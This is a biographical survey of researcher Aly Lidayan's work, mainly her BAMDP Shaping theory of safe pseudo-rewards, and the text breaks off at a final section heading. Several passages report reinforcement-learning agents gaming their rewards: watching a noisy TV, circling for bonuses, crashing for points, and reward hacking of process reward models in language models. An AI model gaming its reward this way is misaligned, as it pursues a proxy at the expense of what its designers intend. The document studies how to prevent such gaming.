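# Aly Lidayan: education, research career and collaborators

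## Education and early work, up to 2020

Aly Lidayan is a computer scientist who began a PhD at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2020, under Stuart Russell and with a fellowship from the Hertz Foundation. Her main work is a theory of the extra rewards that designers use to guide a learning program, and of when those rewards leave its final behaviour unchanged. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell presented the theory in *BAMDP Shaping* (2024). In *ABBEL* (2025), Lidayan, Bjorner and colleagues had agents built on language models act from short written summaries of what they had learned, instead of the full record of what they had seen and done.

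### Rewards and exploration

Much of her research is in reinforcement learning, which trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error to choose actions that earn as much reward as possible over time. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner might be rewarded only when the whole flat is clean. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose its next move from the information it has, such as its sensor readings and the rooms it has already crossed. The policy is poor at first and improves through exploration, which means trying actions with uncertain results to learn something useful for later, such as going through an unfamiliar doorway that may lead to the dirtiest room or to a cupboard.

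The robot learns little from a reward that comes so rarely, so designers add extra rewards, called pseudo-rewards, to the real one. Pseudo-rewards that suit almost any task, such as a bonus for every spot the robot has not visited before, are called intrinsic motivation. Those that suit only this task, such as a bonus for each move towards a dirty kitchen, are usually called reward shaping. Both kinds can lead to reward hacking, which Lidayan and colleagues define as settling on behaviour that maximises the combined rewards at the expense of the real ones. For example, if the kitchen bonus has no matching penalty for moving away, the robot can earn it indefinitely by rolling back and forth in the hall while the kitchen stays dirty.

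### Undergraduate research at MIT

Lidayan received her BS in mathematics with computer science from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 2018. Her early papers and announcements use the name Alyssa Dayan or Alyssa Li Dayan. According to her web page, she did research as a student in Steven Flavell's neuroscience laboratory, the Cocosci (computational cognitive science) lab and the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab. The Hertz Foundation's profile, *Alyssa Dayan*, also mentions research in genomics. It lists a 2017 Amgen Scholarship from the Amgen Foundation and two 2018 awards, MIT's Randolph G. Wei Undergraduate Research Award and the Data Science Prize at MakeMIT, a hackathon.

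The work in the Flavell lab led to the paper *A neural circuit for flexible control of persistent behavioral states*. The team posted a preprint on 5 February 2020, and the journal eLife published the paper on 18 November 2021, more than three years after Lidayan's degree.

### How a worm switches between roaming and dwelling

In that paper, Ji, Madan and colleagues (2021) asked how a nervous system can keep an animal in one state for minutes or hours yet let it switch when its surroundings change. These requirements conflict because the more stable a circuit's state is, the harder it should be to switch.

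The animal was *C. elegans*, a tiny worm that neuroscientists favour because it has only 302 neurons and a fully mapped wiring diagram, as MIT News explained in *Feast or forage?*. On a lawn of bacteria, the worm alternates between roaming, when it runs forward fast, and dwelling, when it moves slowly back and forth. Either state can last tens of minutes, and the worm switches between them abruptly. Worms roam more where food is poor and dwell more where it is rich. Ji and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off between exploring for something better and exploiting what is already there. Reinforcement-learning agents face the same trade-off.

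The team built a microscope that follows a worm as it crawls, and engineered ten neurons to fluoresce when active. They recorded all ten at once, twice a second, in 17 normal worms. A simple statistical model could distinguish roaming from dwelling with over 95% accuracy from these recordings alone. NSM, a neuron that releases serotonin, stood out because it stayed active for minutes at a time during dwelling and its activity rose on average 23 seconds before a worm began dwelling.

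Because timing alone does not establish cause, the team used light to activate chosen neurons and also bred worms that lacked particular signalling molecules. Activating NSM quieted three neurons that are active in roaming, and the worms slowed. This effect largely disappeared in worms without MOD-1, a receptor through which serotonin inhibits other neurons. Activating the neurons that carry MOD-1 in turn silenced NSM. In worms that could not make serotonin properly, NSM's bouts of activity were far shorter. In worms without the receptor for PDF, a signalling molecule that sustains roaming, NSM and a roaming neuron were often active together, and the worms frequently moved at speeds between roaming and dwelling.

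Ji and colleagues concluded that NSM and the neurons with these receptors inhibit each other, so whichever side is active keeps the other quiet and the state persists. None of the neurons through which MOD-1 promotes dwelling connects directly to NSM, so the inhibition must travel through other neurons or by a chemical signal. The team also found no neuron that stays active throughout roaming as NSM does throughout dwelling. They may have missed one, since they recorded only ten of the 302 neurons, or roaming may be the network's default state.

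To study how worms switch between roaming and dwelling, the team trained a small neural network to predict from the other nine neurons whether NSM was about to become active in a roaming worm. The training was weighted so that both answers counted equally, and the network was right more than 70% of the time. Much of its success depended on a neuron called AIA, which gets about 80% of its connections from cells that sense chemicals, including food odours. When the team activated AIA with light, roaming worms slowed within seconds, while dwelling worms gradually sped up over tens of seconds, which suggests that AIA can push the circuit in either direction.

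The effect of silencing AIA depended on where the worm was. Near a dense patch of food, with an odour gradient to follow, worms with a silenced AIA roamed less than normal worms and lost the normal tendency to stop roaming when they began to veer away from the patch. On evenly spread food, they dwelt less. AIA therefore supports roaming near a patch and dwelling on evenly spread food. Ji and colleagues suggest that this difference may depend on whether the worm is eating, which would be consistent with the circuit. NSM responds directly to swallowed bacteria, so smelling food while eating would favour dwelling, and smelling it without eating would favour roaming.

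Lidayan is the fourth of eight authors. The paper credits her with formal analysis, investigation and software, and credits Ji and Flavell with conceiving the study and writing the first draft. It doesn't describe the contributions in more detail, so her part in the neural network or in any single experiment is unknown.

### Drawings from around the world

In 2019, Lidayan worked alone on a smaller project that built on sketch-rnn, a neural network that draws common objects, which Ha (2017) had presented in *Teaching Machines to Draw* while at Google. Her project, *Analyzing Sketches Around the World with sketch-rnn*, used a neural network's internal representation of drawings to compare thousands of sketches by country. For example, someone in South Korea might draw a sandwich with pickled cucumber, and someone in Sweden might draw it open-faced. Lidayan also tried to predict the country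 from the drawing, to find which countries' drawings are most distinctive and which objects vary most from place to place. The IBM Visual AI lab mentored the project, and the AI Art Gallery at NeurIPS 2020, a machine-learning conference, displayed some of the results.

### Predicting traffic at Uber

Between MIT and Berkeley, Lidayan worked as a machine-learning research scientist at Uber's self-driving unit, the Advanced Technologies Group (ATG). According to the Hertz Foundation, she studied prediction and the simulation of human motion for autonomous driving. Her published paper from this job, *MultiXNet* (Djuric, Cui and colleagues, 2020), presents a neural network that finds the vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists around a self-driving car and predicts where each will be over the next three seconds. Lidayan is eleventh of sixteen authors, and the paper does not list their individual contributions.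 Her own publication list, *Publications*, names only Djuric and herself.

The network uses a detailed map and data from lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. It places the last ten lidar sweeps, which cover one second, on an overhead grid of 150 by 100 metres and adds map layers for features such as lanes, crossings and driveways. For each grid cell, it estimates whether a road user is there, its size, the direction it faces, and its position at 30 moments a tenth of a second apart. An earlier model, IntentNet (2018), did most of this for vehicles.

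The Uber team added an estimate of uncertainty to this design. For each future position, the network also predicts the spread of likely errors, both along the direction of travel and across it. Training penalizes a wrong position less if the predicted spread was wide, but it also penalizes a needlessly wide spread, so the network does best when the spread matches its actual errors. A planner can use this estimate to slow the self-driving car early if an oncoming car might swing wide into the lane.

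The network predicts each vehicle's movement a second time. It cuts out a 40-metre square around the vehicle, rotates it so that the vehicle points upwards, and predicts three possible paths (a left turn, a right turn and straight on) with a probability for each. An oncoming driver at a junction may take any of these, and a single predicted path can miss the one the driver takes. The network predicts only one path for pedestrians and cyclists, with no second round, because the team found that this worked best.

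The team tested MultiXNet on nuScenes, a public driving dataset, and on Uber's own ATG4D, which has over a million lidar frames from several North American cities. The table compares it with a version of IntentNet the team had extended to all three kinds of road user. Position error is the distance between the predicted and true positions after three seconds, and sideways error is the part of that distance across the direction of travel. Both are in centimetres and, for vehicles, are based on the path to which MultiXNet assigned the highest probability.

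| Road user and data | Position error, IntentNet | Position error, MultiXNet | Sideways error, IntentNet | Sideways error, MultiXNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles, nuScenes | 118.3 | 105.0 | 37.8 | 29.7 |
| Pedestrians, nuScenes | 83.6 | 80.1 | 46.8 | 43.8 |
| Cyclists, nuScenes | 173.0 | 203.1 | 70.2 | 54.8 |
| Vehicles, ATG4D | 90.4 | 83.1 | 26.0 | 20.2 |
| Pedestrians, ATG4D | 61.8 | 57.2 | 32.9 | 30.5 |
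| Cyclists, ATG4D | 51.7 | 48.5 | 23.5 | 20.7 |

The main result is the improvement for vehicles on both collections of data. Tests on Uber's data with parts of the system removed help to explain it. Adding only the second round of prediction cut the position error for vehicles from 90.4 to 82.2 centimetres, and adding only the uncertainty estimate cut the sideways error from 26.0 to 22.8. Predicting three paths instead of one barely changed the position error, from 83.3 to 83.1 centimetres. Djuric and colleagues attribute this to the measure, which counts only the most probable path, so a correct second guess does not improve the score. Counting the closest of the three paths gives an error of 82.1, still a small gain. The case for predicting several paths depends more on examples such as a large truck that turned from a right-turn lane. IntentNet predicted that it would drive straight on,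 while MultiXNet predicted both a turn and a straight path.

Djuric and colleagues report that their system beat its rivals on all three kinds of road user, but on nuScenes its position error for cyclists was 30 centimetres worse than IntentNet's. Its sideways error was lower, so the extra error must be mostly in how far the cyclists would travel. The problem did not recur on Uber's data, where both systems also detected cyclists much more reliably. The system does not model how road users react to one another, and it uses no cameras or radar.

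The paper went online in June 2020. That month, the Center for Human-Compatible AI introduced her as an incoming PhD student (*Hertz Foundation Awards Fellowship to Alyssa Dayan*, 2020).

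## First years at Berkeley and the study of human exploration

The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) announced Lidayan's Hertz Fellowship on 15 June 2020. The fellowship funds five years of doctoral research and lets fellows choose their projects. *41 Finalists Named for the 2020 Hertz Fellowships* (2020) puts its value at up to $250,000. More than 800 students from 24 universities applied that year, 41 reached the last round of interviews, and 16 won. The Hertz Foundation (2020) wrote in its announcement of the winners that Lidayan hoped to add to knowledge of intelligence and cognition while making smarter, useful technologies possible. Its profile of her also lists a 2020 Excellence Award from Berkeley's department of electrical engineering and computer sciences.

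Russell founded CHAI at Berkeley in 2016 with a grant from Open Philanthropy, and directs it. Its goal, according to CHAI's *About* page, is to turn AI research towards "provably beneficial systems". Russell (2022) explained in *CHAI Progress Report* that researchers usually give a machine a fixed objective. CHAI instead studies machines that are uncertain what people want and learn it from how people behave, which gives the machines a reason to defer to people and let people switch them off. CHAI's faculty include Pieter Abbeel, who works on robotics and reinforcement learning, and its affiliates include Alison Gopnik, a psychologist who studies how children learn. CHAI's *Our People* lists Lidayan as a PhD student from autumn 2020. It also mentions Alexis Wan, an undergraduate intern who worked with Lidayan on how recommendation systems can balance accuracy against variety.

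### Three projects in 2023

In her third year, Lidayan became a Science Envoy for Wonderfest, a science-outreach organisation. Wonderfest's *Alyssa Li Dayan* lists three projects she was working on at the time, two of which led to papers. Her work on finding separate objects in raw images and reasoning about them led to a paper on object rearrangement, and her Bayesian study of reward shaping became *BAMDP Shaping*.

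The remaining project was on skill discovery, in which an agent finds reusable patterns of action on its own. Lidayan was using objectives based on description length, the amount of information needed to write something down. Lidayan's publication list includes no paper on the project.

### Rearranging objects

*Neural Constraint Satisfaction* (Chang, Dayan and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that was given one picture of objects in their current positions and another of where they should be. The program had to move the objects one at a time until the scene matched the second picture. It learned only from recordings of earlier moves, without practising itself or being told what the objects were. Michael Chang led the work during an internship at Meta AI. Lidayan was the second of six authors, with Franziska Meier, Thomas Griffiths, Sergey Levine and Amy Zhang, and the team presented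 the paper at ICLR 2023, a machine-learning conference.

The difficulty is that seven blocks and 16 places to put them allow more than 10<sup>16</sup> possible sequences. A program that stores whole scenes can look up how to move a red block past three others, but this helps little when the block is blue or there are six others.

The team's program avoids this with two levels of abstraction. At the lower level, a neural network represents each picture as a set of objects and describes each object by a type, such as its colour, and a state, such as its location. During training, the network predicts what the scene will look like after each recorded move. It can alter only the states, not the types, so whatever a move can change ends up in the state.

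At the upper level, the program builds a map of possible moves. For each recording, it finds the object whose state changed most. It groups similar states, makes each group a point on the map, and labels the link between two points with the action that took an object from one to the other. The map ignores object type, so a move learned from a red block also works for a blue one. To solve a new task, the program pairs each object with the one of the same type in the goal picture, picks the object whose state differs most from its goal, and looks up the action that links the two states. If the map has no such link, the program acts at random.

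The recordings always showed four objects, and the team tested the program on four to seven. They measured the net share of misplaced objects that the program moved to the correct place. With blocks that differed only in colour, the program's score fell from 94% with four blocks to 89% with seven in one version of the task, and from 89% to 70% in another. No competing method scored above 16%. On a simulated table of objects with varied shapes and sizes, the program's score fell from 64% with four objects to 41% with seven, and from 47% to 22% when the goal picture gave places for only some of the objects. The competing methods scored 1% or less on the table tasks.

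A further test supports the team's explanation for the gap. When the map stored whole scenes instead of single objects, the program did about as well as choosing moves at random. However, the task was much simpler than handling real objects. Each action moved exactly one object, no object hid another, and moving one never required moving another first, as it would in a stack.

### People and agents in the same game

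Lidayan's work with Abbeel and Gopnik dealt directly with exploration. Eliza Kosoy, Gopnik and others had already compared children with AI agents in three-dimensional mazes in *Exploring Exploration* (2020). Most computational studies of human exploration used much simpler settings, often with only a couple of actions. Du, Kosoy and colleagues moved the comparison to a richer game in *What can AI Learn from Human Exploration?* (2023). Lidayan was one of the paper's three equal first authors. They presented the work at NeurIPS workshops, including in a talk that CHAI announced under the same title. Lidayan, Du and colleagues gave a fuller version in *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (2025).

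The game was Crafter, which resembles Minecraft. The player walks around a grid world, finds food and water, fights off attackers and gathers materials for tools. Some achievements depend on others. For example, making a pickaxe requires a crafting table, which requires wood. When the character dies, the player starts again with nothing in a new, randomly generated world. The team lengthened the days and removed five advanced actions so the rest would fit on a handheld controller.

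The team recruited 24 adults on the Berkeley campus and 51 children at a museum. It analysed data from only 26 of the children, all aged eight or over, because the game was too hard for younger ones. It also excluded anyone who did not finish a single game or was interrupted too much by onlookers. Participants watched a short video about the buttons and then played for up to 20 minutes, with no set goal or visible score.

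For comparison, the team trained 13 agents in each of three settings, each for a million steps. NovelD, an approach related to information gain, rewarded agents for crossing from familiar situations into new ones. APT, an approach based on entropy, rewarded them for visiting varied situations. The third setting mainly rewarded achievements in the game. The team also ran agents that pressed buttons at random.

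### Entropy, information gain and empowerment

The team then asked how well three mathematical measures matched success at exploring. It reduced each moment of play to what the player was facing and carrying, and whether their health or supplies had just improved. It left out ordinary walking.

- **Entropy** is high when a player spreads their time evenly over many situations. If *p*(*s*) is the share of time spent in situation *s*, entropy is −Σ *p*(*s*) log *p*(*s*). With logarithms to base 2, a player who divides the time equally among eight situations has an entropy of 3 bits, and one who never leaves the same situation has zero.
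- **Information gain** is how much a player learns about what actions do. The team estimated it by counting. Trying an action *N* times in the same situation is worth log(1 + *N*), so the first try adds about eight times as much as the eleventh. The score is the average gain per action.
- **Empowerment** is how much control a player has over what happens next. Formally, it is the most that a choice of action can tell an observer about the next situation. If eight buttons reliably produce eight different results, empowerment is 3 bits, and if they all do the same thing, it is zero. The team calculated this from what each player had actually tried and added it up over all situations.

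*Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) uses similar categories, sorting rewards for exploration by whether they depend on an agent's predictions, the variety of situations it visits, or the link between its choices and their outcomes.

### Which measures matched success

Adults explored best, beating the agents trained on NovelD and APT on all five of the team's scores and the children on all but one. The scores covered achievements and how much of the map a player visited. The agents rewarded for achievements matched the adults on the average number of achievements per game, though this score is very close to what they were rewarded for. Agents also needed over 100 times as much play as people to reach similar results. At the paper's figure of about 500 steps in 100 seconds, a person could take only about 6,000 steps in 20 minutes.

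Both adults and children with higher entropy and empowerment tended to unlock more achievements. Information gain did not consistently correlate with success, perhaps because players can raise it by trying every button everywhere, even though most buttons do nothing. In the 2023 version, information gain also had a consistent positive correlation with success, so that result depended on the data or how the team analysed them.

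Entropy rose quickly at first and then levelled off, while empowerment kept rising steadily. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that designers could reward entropy early in training and empowerment later. They did not test this, since they trained no agent to seek empowerment. Rewarding a measure also may not raise it. APT was designed to increase entropy, but its agents ended with less entropy than the other trained agents.

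Information gain may still be a useful reward for agents, even if it matches human success poorly. *From Curiosity to Competence* (2025) found that it made agents explore more thoroughly than a novelty bonus did. The study also combined information gain with empowerment, on the grounds that an agent must know what its actions do before it can calculate how much control it has.

### What the correlations can establish

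The correlations do not establish that the players were seeking variety or control. Someone who only wants to make a pickaxe will still pass through many situations and learn to control more of them. Some of the correlation may also come from overlap between the measures and the scores, because many achievements put something new in the player's hands, which counts as a new situation and can raise both entropy and empowerment. Lidayan and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on how they defined a situation, and that 50 people are too few for broad conclusions.

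Studies of what people choose provide the stronger evidence about motive. For example, Lidayan and colleagues cite Brändle and colleagues (2023), who found that players of Little Alchemy, a game about combining elements, preferred actions that opened up more possibilities later.

Prior knowledge complicates the comparison with agents. Most participants had played Minecraft (77% of the children and 54% of the adults), and even a newcomer knows that trees provide wood and that skeletons are probably dangerous. The agents had to learn all this from nothing. Lidayan and colleagues reply that knowledge is useless to an agent without an objective. This is a good reason to study objectives, but it doesn't show how much of the human advantage came from them, because a person and an agent with the same objective could still learn at very different speeds.

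### Children who talk to themselves

The team also transcribed what 17 children and 23 adults said while playing. Psychologists since Lev Vygotsky have found that children often think aloud, especially when they meet an obstacle. In this study, children talked to themselves at about 16 words a minute and adults at about eight.

The team used a language model, GPT-3.5, to pick out remarks that expressed a goal ("I need meat!") or asked a question. Goals made up 21% of the children's remarks and 10% of the adults', while questions made up 12–13% for both groups. Children who voiced goals more often unlocked more achievements per game, with a strong correlation of 0.8. There was no such link for questions or for adults' goals. Adults who talked more tended to do worse, although this was statistically significant only for entropy.

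The correlation of 0.8 comes from just ten children, since the team left out those who made fewer than five remarks. The team had not planned this analysis and did not adjust the result for the number of comparisons. Talking about goals may help children focus, as Lidayan and colleagues suggest, but children who are doing well may also have more goals to talk about. The researchers call the finding preliminary and say that a larger, preregistered study is needed.

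### Her part in the study

Lidayan worked on the AI agents, the analysis of behaviour and speech, and the writing, according to the paper's list of contributions. Du and Kosoy helped design the experiment and collected data from participants, and Rufova worked on data collection and speech analysis. Abbeel and Gopnik contributed to the design and discussions of the results. Funders included the Hertz Foundation and CHAI.

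As of December 2025, Lidayan's publication list included only the 2023 workshop version. *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* (2025), a study of how children and adults learn about cause and effect, also cites that version.

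## A theory of safe pseudo-rewards, with Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell

*BAMDP Shaping*, which Lidayan wrote with Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell, presents her theory of pseudo-rewards. They posted it on 9 September 2024 and revised it in March 2025, and it appeared at ICLR 2025. Dennis is a former doctoral student at CHAI, where his earlier work included unsupervised environment design, in which one program generates training tasks for another and adapts them as the second one learns.

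### The noisy television

A common kind of intrinsic motivation rewards an agent for reaching situations it predicts badly, since a bad prediction often means there is something left to learn. In 2018, Yuri Burda and colleagues showed how this can fail by placing a television showing random images in a simulated maze. The agent could never learn to predict the next image, so the bonus never ran out and the agent kept watching. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) mentions a programmer who ran into the same problem while training an agent to play Pokémon. It also describes a real case much like the robot vacuum in the hall, in which a 1998 agent rode a bicycle in small circles to keep collecting a reward for approaching its goal.

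Designers often shrink the bonus until the bad behaviour stops, but this weakens the guidance and doesn't guarantee safety. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell found a form of pseudo-reward that is safe at any size. The designer gives each state *s* a score, or potential, Φ(*s*), such as its nearness to the goal. The pseudo-reward for moving from *s* to *s*′ is then γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*), where γ is a discount factor, usually just below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. A cyclist who rides in circles now loses the reward for approaching the goal when moving away from it again. Over an endless run, the pseudo-rewards add up to −Φ of the starting state whatever the agent does, so the best policy stays the same. Ng and colleagues also proved that no other pseudo-reward for single moves is safe in every task.

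This potential depends only on the agent's current state, so bonuses for novelty or learning do not fit this form. Whether a place is new, for example, depends on where the agent has already been.

### Making learning part of the task

Lidayan and colleagues add the agent's past to the description of the task. The standard description is a Markov decision process (MDP), made up of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving between states. In a Bayes-adaptive MDP (BAMDP), each state also contains the agent's history, everything it has observed so far. The model starts from a prior, which gives the probability of each task the agent might face. A learning algorithm is then a policy for the BAMDP, since it chooses an action from the current situation and the history. A Bayes-optimal algorithm receives the most reward on average across the possible tasks, including reward received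 while it is still learning.

One example in the paper is a caterpillar on a weed that provides 21 units of reward per step. A nearby bush has a 10% chance of providing 150 per step and otherwise provides nothing, and each crossing subtracts 5 from the reward. With γ = 0.95, staying on the weed forever is worth 420, and moving to the bush for good is worth 280 on average. Checking the bush and returning if it is empty is worth 600. An algorithm that only compares fixed plans under its current beliefs never leaves the weed, because 420 is more than 280.

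Lidayan and colleagues split the value of a BAMDP state into two parts:

- **Value of information** is what the agent's knowledge adds to its future rewards. Finding out whether the bush has food is valuable because the caterpillar can then choose the better plant.
- **Value of opportunity** is what the physical situation is worth given only what the agent could know at the start. If a goal is visible from the beginning, walking towards it teaches the agent nothing but brings the reward closer.

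Pseudo-rewards help when they make up for a value that the agent underestimates, and mislead the agent when they track something else. The television bonus rewards unpredictability as a sign of information, but random images contain no useful information.

The split also helps explain empowerment, which the Crafter study measured in human players. Empowerment equals the variety of an agent's actions minus the uncertainty about which action it took once the result is known. Rewarding variety encourages the agent to try things and so gain information. Subtracting the uncertainty steers it away from situations where its actions make no difference, such as being caught by a predator. This fits an earlier finding that agents seeking empowerment will barricade themselves in a tiny corner to escape lava, even though this leaves them few places to go.

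### How the pseudo-rewards cancel

The paper's central proposal, the BAMPF, applies the 1999 formula to the agent's whole history. If *h*<sub>*t*</sub> is the history after step *t* and φ is a score for histories, the pseudo-reward is

*F*(*h*<sub>*t*</sub>) = γφ(*h*<sub>*t*</sub>) − φ(*h*<sub>*t*−1</sub>).

The score might be the number of new places the agent has found. Suppose that γ = 0.9 and that the agent finds a new place on each of its first two moves but not on its third, so φ goes from 0 to 1 to 2 and stays at 2. The pseudo-rewards are:

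- 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9
- 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8
- 0.9 × 2 − 2 = −0.2

Discounting multiplies the 0.8 by 0.9 and the −0.2 by 0.9², so the total is 0.9 + 0.72 − 0.162 = 1.458. This is exactly 0.9³ × 2, the final score discounted over three steps. The reason is clear when the sum is written out in full:

(0.9 × 1 − 0) + (0.9² × 2 − 0.9 × 1) + (0.9³ × 2 − 0.9² × 2)

Each score in between is added once and subtracted once at the same discount, so it cancels. Only the starting score, here zero, and the discounted final score remain. If φ stays at 2, the discounted final score falls to about 0.01 after 50 moves, and in an endless run it vanishes as long as φ is bounded. In a short run it does not vanish, and the agent can increase it by ending with a higher score.

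### The guarantee for meta-RL

Ordinary RL searches for a good policy in one task, while meta-RL searches for a good learning algorithm by trying candidates on many tasks. In the paper's version, the meta-learner that improves the candidates receives the pseudo-rewards, while the candidates observe only the real rewards. Lidayan and colleagues proved that a pseudo-reward is guaranteed to keep the best algorithm Bayes-optimal for the real rewards on any set of tasks if and only if it is a BAMPF.

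A BAMPF is sufficient because, after the cancellation, it only subtracts the starting score from every algorithm's expected total, which leaves their ranking unchanged. An algorithm that falls slightly short of the best with the pseudo-rewards falls short by the same amount without them.

The team proved that a BAMPF is necessary by constructing a counterexample for any other pseudo-reward. When the pseudo-reward for one action exceeds what the BAMPF formula allows by Δ, the counterexample is a task in which a different action earns Δ/2 more real reward. The excess makes that better action look worse by Δ/2. Every other form of pseudo-reward therefore fails in some task, though it may be harmless in the task a designer has in mind.

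The team tested the theorem on a two-armed bandit, a game in which the player repeatedly chooses between two arms. One arm, chosen at random, paid out 90% of the time and the other 10%, and each game lasted ten pulls. Without pseudo-rewards, the meta-learner gradually produced algorithms that pulled the worse arm less often. The team then added a BAMPF that counted pulls of whichever arm had paid out first. With it, the meta-learner found good algorithms sooner and still reached the best strategy. When the team used the same count directly as a bonus, the meta-learner settled on an algorithm that kept pulling the first arm to pay out, even when it was the worse one.

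### The guarantee for ordinary RL

In ordinary RL, an agent usually trains over many episodes, such as attempts at a maze. Each episode ends after a limited number of steps, so the final term does not vanish, and a policy could earn extra reward by raising its score before the end.

The theorem for ordinary RL therefore also requires that the score φ have a limit and never fall during training. Then, for any margin ε, after some point in training, a policy that maximises the combined rewards earns within ε of the best possible real reward. This is because the score must eventually almost stop rising, leaving the agent almost nothing to gain by pushing it up. The theorem does not specify when that point comes. It also assumes episodes of equal length, so if one ends early, the designer has to add the remaining pseudo-rewards at its last step.

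One test used 100 levers, one of which gave a reward of 10 every time. The score was the number of different levers the agent had tried, which cannot fall or exceed 100. With γ = 0.9 and 40 levers tried, pulling an old lever gives a pseudo-reward of 0.9 × 40 − 40 = −4, and pulling a new one gives 0.9 × 41 − 40 = −3.1. Pulling the new lever gives 0.9 more at first but lowers every later pseudo-reward by 0.1, and these reductions add up to exactly 0.9 after discounting. Over 32 runs, agents with this BAMPF tried more levers on average than agents that explored only at random, and still settled on the rewarding lever. Agents with a bonus for varying their last ten pulls kept switching between the rewarding lever and others.

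Mountain Car was a harder test. A car in a valley is too weak to drive straight up to the goal, so it must first back up the opposite slope to gain momentum. It loses 1 point per step, for up to 200 steps. The team compared three pseudo-rewards, with ten runs of each:

| Pseudo-reward | Result |
|---|---|
| The car's current distance from the bottom | The car went further at first, then learned to avoid the goal and keep collecting the bonus |
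| The 1999 formula, with that distance as the score | The best policy stayed the same, but the car learned no faster |
| A BAMPF, with the greatest distance so far as the score | The car learned to reach the goal sooner and did not exploit the bonus |

Lidayan and colleagues suggest that the 1999 formula did not help because the car lost its pseudo-rewards whenever it rolled back, which it must do to build momentum. The greatest distance the car has reached does not fall when it rolls back.

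### Fixing the television bonus

Prediction error rises and falls, so it does not meet the conditions for ordinary RL. The team replaced it with two pseudo-rewards. One uses the 1999 formula to reward unfamiliar places, with unfamiliarity measured by a model that stays fixed during each episode. The other is a BAMPF whose score is the best accuracy the agent's predictions have reached on a fixed set of moves. Watching random images cannot keep improving that accuracy, so the agent has no reason to keep watching them.

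The team tested this in a row of eight positions, with a television near the start and a reward at the far end. With a large enough bonus for prediction error, the agent reliably learned to watch television and earned almost no real reward. With the replacement, it found the reward sooner than an agent without pseudo-rewards and kept collecting it.

The test favoured the replacement because the team set the fixed model's errors by hand and made them largest in the half of the row that contained the reward, which pointed the agent in the right direction. However, the accuracy score also helped on its own.

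### What the guarantee does not cover

The guarantee protects the real reward from the added ones, but it does not help if the real reward is wrong. The paper cites an agent in a racing game that learned to crash repeatedly because crashing earned points, although its designers wanted it to win the race. A BAMPF would preserve this behaviour if points were the real reward. It could prevent the crashing only if the designers made winning the real reward and used points as guidance.

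Lidayan's theorems apply once someone has written down the right reward and needs a safe way to help the agent find it. This limits what they can contribute to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. Much of the difficulty in alignment, including the problem CHAI was founded to study, is that people cannot fully specify what they want.

The guarantee also does not ensure faster learning. The 1999 formula, for example, did not help in Mountain Car. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, points out that researchers have proved much more about when shaping is safe than about when it is useful. Adding a constant to every potential should, in theory, make no difference to the best policy, but in one set of experiments with neural networks it changed how well shaping worked.

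Lidayan and colleagues acknowledge that designers must convert a bonus into a safe form by hand. For ordinary RL, the designer must find a score that captures the purpose of the bonus, has a limit and never falls. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) describes a way to learn a potential during training with help from a model that interprets images, but that potential measures how close a state is to the goal, not how much the agent has learned.

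The experiments are also small: two arms, 100 levers, a car in a valley and a row of eight positions. They illustrate the theorems but do not show whether designers can find good scores for complex games or robots.

### The dispute over the end of an episode

Grant Forbes and colleagues at North Carolina State University had already proposed a different way to make intrinsic motivation safe, in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024). Their method leaves the bonuses unchanged during an episode and subtracts their total at the last step. The bonuses then total zero for every policy, so they cannot change which policy is best.

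Lidayan and colleagues object to this when the bonus measures the value of information, because what an agent learns in one episode remains useful in the next. A caterpillar that has found food in the bush can go straight there next time. The researchers did set the score to zero at the end of each bandit game, but the algorithm started afresh in the next game, so what it had learned was of no further use.

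The objection is about what the bonus should represent, and it does not show that the rival method is unsafe. Forbes's safety guarantee is stronger for ordinary RL, because it preserves the best policies exactly, regardless of how long training has lasted. Forbes and colleagues found in small grid worlds that cancelled bonuses could still speed up learning, so cancelling them does not remove all their guidance. Their method also converts existing bonuses automatically, but it excludes most empowerment bonuses because it requires bonuses that do not depend on later actions. Lidayan and colleagues did not compare the two methods experimentally, so it is unclear how much the lost value of information matters in practice.

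The rival method has a more practical problem, which Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) reported themselves in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*. Later rewards count for less, so cancelling an early bonus at the end of a long episode takes a much larger penalty. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a bonus of 1 at the first of 1,000 steps requires a penalty of about 23,000 at the last.

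Their new method, ADOPS, adjusts the bonus at each step rather than making the whole correction at the end of an episode. It uses the agent's own estimates of future real and added rewards to ensure that an action with a lower real value never looks best. In Montezuma's Revenge, a video game that requires long exploration, ADOPS kept the benefit of intrinsic motivation, while the earlier corrections did not. The paper does not cite Lidayan's work and is not a reply to it.

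The group later applied cancellation to language models. In *Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models*, Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2026) studied a reward for each step of a model's reasoning, added to a reward for the correct answer. They subtracted the average step reward from every step, so that the step rewards sum to zero without a huge final penalty. In a dataset of about 84,000 responses, the original rewards were wrong for 48%, meaning that a correct response got less than the top score or a wrong response got the top score. Both this correction and a version of ADOPS reduced the figure to zero. Lidayan's objection applies less here, because the step rewards measure the quality of one response rather than knowledge for later use. This paper does not cite her work either.

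### How a 2026 survey rates the result

Bahrpeyma's survey, published in August 2026, sorts methods into five classes by the strength of their guarantees. The top class, for results that preserve the best solution exactly, includes Lidayan's meta-RL theorem and, under their own assumptions, Forbes's original method and ADOPS. Lidayan's theorem for ordinary RL is in the third class, for other formal results, because it guarantees only a nearly optimal policy after enough training.

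Bahrpeyma calls Lidayan's framework "a broad unifying account" and credits it with formalising how an agent's changing knowledge affects the guidance it needs. The ratings apply to the mathematics. The survey did not independently confirm that either of her guarantees holds in systems that learn with deep neural networks.

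## Language-model agents, and her position in 2026

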